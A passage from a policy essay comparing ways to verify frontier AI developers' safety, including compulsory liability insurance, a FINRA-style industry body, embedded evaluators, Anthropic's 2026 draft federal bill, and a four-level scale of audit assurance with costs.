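### Making insurers do the checking

Weil would rather replace the IVO with an insurer. Every large developer would have to carry at least as much liability insurance as the government requires. The insurer would examine the developer, or hire specialists to do it, and would pay when the developer's models caused harm. It could also refuse to renew a policy until the developer fixed a problem. The insurer would lose money if it was too lenient and the customer if it was too strict. American car insurers already fund an institute that rates cars on safety, including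 how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

A compulsory minimum would change the earlier example, in which a $2 million testing programme halved a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $50 billion accident. The programme saved the insurer very little because the policy paid out at most $500 million. With a $10 billion limit, the programme would cut the insurer's expected payouts by $5 million a year, so the insurer would demand the testing. The insurer would break even at a limit of $4 billion.

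Insurers have too little financial incentive to prevent the worst outcomes, because the policy limit caps their losses. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a developer had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing that much damage, halving the chance would prevent $80 million of expected harm a year, but an insurer with a $10 billion limit would save only $50,000 in expected payouts.

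Weil concedes this and says an insurer facing such a risk has no more at stake than a paid auditor. For these risks, he would make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests making all developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American reactor owners do. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens. All of these could raise the amount of money at stake, but not to $16 trillion.

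Weil also wants public oversight of the risks that insurance doesn't price. That weakens his argument against IVOs, because those risks demand the most expertise from a public body. He replies that precautions against ordinary losses, such as containing models better during tests, also help against catastrophes. This is plausible for cyberattacks, but less so for biological weapons, where ordinary losses may be close to zero before an attack.

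Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, because insurers will have few claims to cover if courts rarely make developers pay. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such things. A compulsory scheme might do better, because a developer that needed a policy to operate would have to let the insurer check.

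Insurers also price risk without deciding how much is acceptable. A rich developer could pay a high premium and release a risky model anyway. Weil would say that the premium makes the developer bear the cost, which is a reasonable answer for damage that money can repair.

### One body for the whole industry

A developer can't shop around if there is only one body. One example of such a body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbroking firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join it. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects the firms, and can fine or expel them. Members' fees pay for most of this. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

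Lawyers call this a self-regulatory organisation. An AI version could pay its staff more than the civil service does and write a common test for every developer, with a government agency approving the thresholds. It would also have more power than the nuclear operators' institute, since a firm that FINRA expels generally can't keep dealing with the public. Congress could protect such a body from antitrust suits.

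The main danger is that the industry would control the outside body. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so no single firm can easily dominate it. An AI body might get most of its money from five developers, and it would need them to lend it experts. Public members could hold most of its board seats, and the agency supervising it could write a test itself if the body's test was too weak. Both safeguards would help only if the agency had people who could recognise a weak test.

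Brundage and colleagues prefer an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise the accounting firms that audit public companies. The AI body would set standards for auditors, subject to government approval, and could withdraw their accreditation. It might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as the experts in Gujarat repeated the measurements. Private auditors would still do the audits, so this could be combined with IVOs.

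### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside testers see a model for a few weeks before release. An embedded evaluator would work inside the company for months or years and could watch a dangerous ability emerge during training. METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic was closer to this arrangement, but it depended on an invitation.

Brundage and colleagues describe a demanding version of auditing as a long-term goal. The lead auditor would stay for several years, with the authority to examine any system or decision and interview anyone relevant. The auditor would see training runs and exceptions to safety rules as they happened and have continuous access to the company's internal messages about safety.

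Evaluators who spend years in the same building as a developer's staff may start to share their views, and may also hope to work for the developer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same problem with the inspectors it stations at American nuclear plants, so it limits how long they can stay at one site. AI evaluators would need similar limits, and a waiting period before they could take a job with the developer. More importantly, the developer shouldn't be able to remove evaluators when it likes, because they would know that an unwelcome report could get them removed.

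The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | Who writes the test | Who can remove the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Random assignment | A central pool | The state | The regulator |
| Regulatory markets | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The private regulator, to meet public goals | The government; the developer can switch |
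| IVOs, as usually proposed | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The IVO, to meet public goals | The government; the developer can switch |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The law, which makes membership compulsory | All members, through fees | The organisation, with government approval | The supervising agency or the legislature |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer chooses an insurer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer or its specialists | Insurance regulators; the developer can switch |
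| Embedded evaluators by agreement | The developer and the evaluator | Depends on the agreement | Usually the evaluator | The developer, by ending access |
| Embedded evaluators by law | A public body | A levy or public money | The evaluator or the public body | The public body |

A developer that can switch verifiers can punish a strict one by leaving, even if only the government can revoke the verifier's licence. This matters less in the insurance model, at least for ordinary losses, because a lenient insurer has to pay the claims.

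### Anthropic's draft bill

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft of a federal law. The company has an interest in how the government regulates it, so the draft is best read as one side's opening offer. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the draft as early, private and one of several competing proposals.

Under the bill, the largest developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists would have 72 hours to tell the department.

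The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

These are real powers. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes Anthropic as saying that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". Compulsory outside review would also go further than California's SB 53. But the draft would suit Anthropic in other ways. It would require the Commerce Department to go to a judge first, which would seem to prevent a repeat of the June export order. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure,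 outside evaluation and incident reporting. A company can have good reasons for wanting both, and a judge is a sensible check on a secret decision, but a legislator should ask what the states would lose.

The published summaries don't explain who would choose or pay the evaluators. Registration alone wouldn't make them independent, since Gujarat's dishonest auditors were certified too. The draft would be much stronger if the department assigned the evaluators and paid them from a levy on developers.

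### How sure an audit can be

Even an independent auditor may not have looked very hard. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to state its assurance level, meaning how confident the auditor is in the conclusion. They propose four levels:

| Level | Time and access | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; access to several versions of one system, with some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company hides |
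| 2, moderate | Months; deeper access, internal records and staff interviews | Carelessness; company results that don't hold up when the auditor repeats the test | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and decisions | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
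| 4, very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including quite small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they recommended level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They didn't think level 3 or 4 was feasible yet. Level 4 is meant for situations such as a treaty between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

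The assurance level doesn't show whether the company is safe. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Whether the auditor judges the safeguards to be good depends on the standard it compares them with, which might come from a law, industry practice or the company's own policy.

Keeping the level separate from the standard also lets people ask for different amounts of certainty about the same rule. A business choosing a chatbot may accept a few weeks of checking, while a government that suspects fraud needs much more.

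Combining the two would mislead people. Suppose a company's policy allows it to release any model that fails at least once in ten attempts to break into a simulated network, so a model that succeeds nine times would still pass. An auditor with full access might spend three years there and report, with high assurance, that the company always follows this policy. Another auditor might spend three weeks checking a model against a much stricter rule and find no problem. The first report gives much stronger evidence of compliance, but with a much worse rule. A law that required only "a level 3 audit" would let somebody else, quite possibly the developer, set the rule.

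Brundage and colleagues also have interests here. Their lead organisation, AVERI, promotes AI auditing, and Fortune (2026) reports that its funders include Fathom, which backs IVOs, and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on AI insurance. Weil and Ball are among the paper's many contributors. The paper doesn't recommend a particular way of paying auditors, because the evidence on the alternatives is thin, but it calls for progress on the question by the end of 2026.

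The scheme requires someone other than the developer to pay auditors only from level 3 upwards. The evidence from Gujarat suggests starting at a lower level, because auditors there did short, simple checks and the source of their pay was still part of the problem. Money shouldn't be much of an obstacle. Level 2 audits of ten developers at $1 million each would cost $10 million, or 0.05% of the yearly revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion.
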